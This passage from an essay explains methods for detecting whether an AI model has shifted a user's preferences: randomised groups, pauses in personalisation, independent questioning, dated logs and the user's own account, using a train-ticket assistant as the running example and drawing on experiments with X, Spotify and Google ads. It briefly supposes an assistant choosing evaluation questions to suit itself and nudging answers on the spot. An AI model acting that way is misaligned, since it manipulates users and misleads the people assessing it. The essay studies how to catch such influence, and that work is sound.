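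Smaller effects take more people to detect. Suppose 40% of the timetable group prefer fast trains. A tester needs about 385 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% in the other group, at the usual 5% significance level. She needs about 9,500 per group to detect a rise to 42%. An assistant's developer could easily find that many users, but an outside researcher would struggle to.

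A difference between groups during an experiment may come from what people see that day. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang of Google address this by treating two groups differently for a period, often about three months, and then treating both identically. Any difference that remains comes from the earlier treatment. Google found from such studies that showing more ads changed how willing people were to click on them later, and it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

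This design is harder to use with a system that learns, because the system may not treat users the same way even when its settings are the same. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities telling people to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% among users who got the campaign, and increased use persisted for weeks after it ended. They argue that people's responses revealed a liking for celebrity videos that the recommender had underestimated, so it kept showing them more. Use may therefore have risen without any change in the users' tastes.

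To find out whether an assistant changed its users, a tester must therefore also stop it from using what it learned during the experiment. She could give both groups the same plain timetable for a few weeks and then ask them the same questions.

### Pausing personalisation

A pause can also be useful with only one person. The traveller could use a plain timetable for a month and then answer the questions again. If her weight on time returned from 0.45 to 0.55, the price remarks probably caused the earlier drop, although something else that month could explain the return. Repeating the pause in randomly chosen weeks would make coincidence less likely.

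But if nothing changes during the pause, this is only weak evidence that the assistant had no influence. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25.2% of those switched to the algorithm came to regard the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Switching the algorithm off made no detectable difference to this view among people who had been using it.

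Gauthier and colleagues think part of the reason is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after they turned it off. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure. Either way, a study that only switched the algorithm off would have missed the effect. The traveller's assistant could also leave behind something that keeps influencing her during a pause, such as a railcard valid only on slow trains.

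### Why averages leave one person's case undecided

The X experiment is good evidence that the algorithm changed some people's views. It does not show whether the algorithm caused the view of a particular user who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one and regards the investigations as unacceptable.

If the algorithm dissuaded nobody, then 19.6% would have held the view anyway and the other 5.6% hold it because of the algorithm. The chance that it caused this user's view is then 5.6/25.2, or about 22%. But the same averages would result if the algorithm had persuaded all of the 25.2% and dissuaded a different 19.6%, which would make the chance 100%. That extreme is far-fetched, but the averages alone don't exclude it or any chance between 22% and 100%.

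A larger experiment would make the two percentages more precise but would not remove this uncertainty, because each person would still experience only one of the two feeds. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) studied 852,937 Spotify users who had never streamed a podcast there. Some saw personalised podcast suggestions, and others saw podcasts popular with people of their age, sex and country. Personalisation raised the average number of podcast streams by 28.9%. They estimate that the increase came from people who would have streamed no podcasts without personalisation, and that these people averaged about 1.5 streams each. Their method cannot identify which users they were.

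Group results can still guide decisions about an assistant. If price remarks lower the average weight users give to time, the developer can remove the remarks for everyone. A tester can also be more suspicious of the traveller's fall to 0.45. But she can't conclude that the traveller's true preference is 0.55 and correct the profile, because the traveller may be one of the people who would have changed without the remarks.

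### Questions, records and the user's own account

Other methods collect more evidence about the one person. An independent organisation could choose the questions without the assistant's help and put them to the traveller while keeping the assistant's predictions hidden. This would catch questions chosen to suit the assistant and answers that it influences on the spot. It would miss a lasting shift in her preferences, because she would sincerely give anyone the same answer. Kanwal and Tran note that independent questioners can also distort answers through the wording and order of their questions, so they should keep both the same from one round to the next.

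Researchers who work independently of a platform also have less access to data about its users. Gauthier and colleagues avoided any conflict of interest by working without X's cooperation, but they had to rely mostly on participants' own reports of which feed they had used. Their sample was too small to study differences between kinds of users.

Dated records of earlier answers show when a preference changed. In the PRISM-X study, Kirk and colleagues could show people exactly what they had written in 2023 because the researchers had kept their answers. A tester should also have a dated log of what the assistant recommended and said. If the traveller began to give time less weight in October and the assistant first mentioned prices in November, its remarks did not start the change. If the remarks came first, they could be the cause, but so could anything else that happened around that time.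 The most valuable record is from before she first used the assistant, and nobody can create it afterwards.

The tester can also ask the traveller how the change came about and whether she endorses it. She may name a cause that no log contains, such as shorter hours at work, or say that she regrets the change. Her account will leave out any influence she did not notice. Her endorsement cannot settle whether the change was legitimate, as with Bob's conversion. Kanwal and Tran measure endorsement at one chosen moment but mention that a designer could require it over a longer period. Asking again a few months later would reveal regrets that take time to form.

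The methods also differ in what they cost.

| Method | People needed | Effort | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised groups | Hundreds for a large effect, thousands for a small one | Months of work for the tester; some users go without features they would like | The tester holds many people's answers but can publish only averages |
| Pause in personalisation | One, if the influence fades quickly; otherwise groups | The user does more of the work herself during the pause | Little new information beyond her answers |
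| Independent questions | One | A few minutes per round, and someone must pay the questioner | Another organisation learns her preferences |
| Dated records | One | Very little after the first answers | A long history of her preferences and conversations could leak |
| Her own account of the change | One | A few minutes of careful thought | The reason may be private, such as an illness |

For train tickets, dated records and a short conversation are probably enough. Kanwal and Tran argue that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows. On that view, the developer of an assistant that people confide in every day should pay for randomised groups, even though no single user could justify the cost.

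### When everyone already uses AI

All of these comparisons get harder as AI use spreads. In the X experiment, 76% of participants were already using the algorithmic feed when the study began, so the experiment could not measure the views they held before using it. New users of one assistant will increasingly have used another. Even people who avoid assistants will have friends who rely on them, and may pick up those friends' tastes. A group without the assistant is then still influenced by AI, so its preferences do not show what people would want in a world without that influence.

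Randomly assigning people to different systems still gives useful information. Suppose one group of travellers uses an assistant that remarks on prices, and another uses the same assistant without those remarks. After three months, the average weight on time is 0.45 in the first group and 0.52 in the second. The remarks lowered it by about 0.07, and we can estimate this without knowing what either group would have wanted with no assistant. The Spotify and Wayfair experiments also compared systems with each other, since both groups in each experiment saw recommendations.

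Such a comparison cannot detect influence that the two systems share. If both assistants make people more impatient by the same amount, the difference between them is zero. Adding a less similar alternative, such as a plain timetable or a human travel agent, would reveal some of that shared influence. The human tutor in Kanwal and Tran's proposal is another such alternative. A tutor also changes students, but a school choosing between a tutor and an AI system needs to know how their effects differ. It can measure that difference without finding a student whom nobody has influenced.
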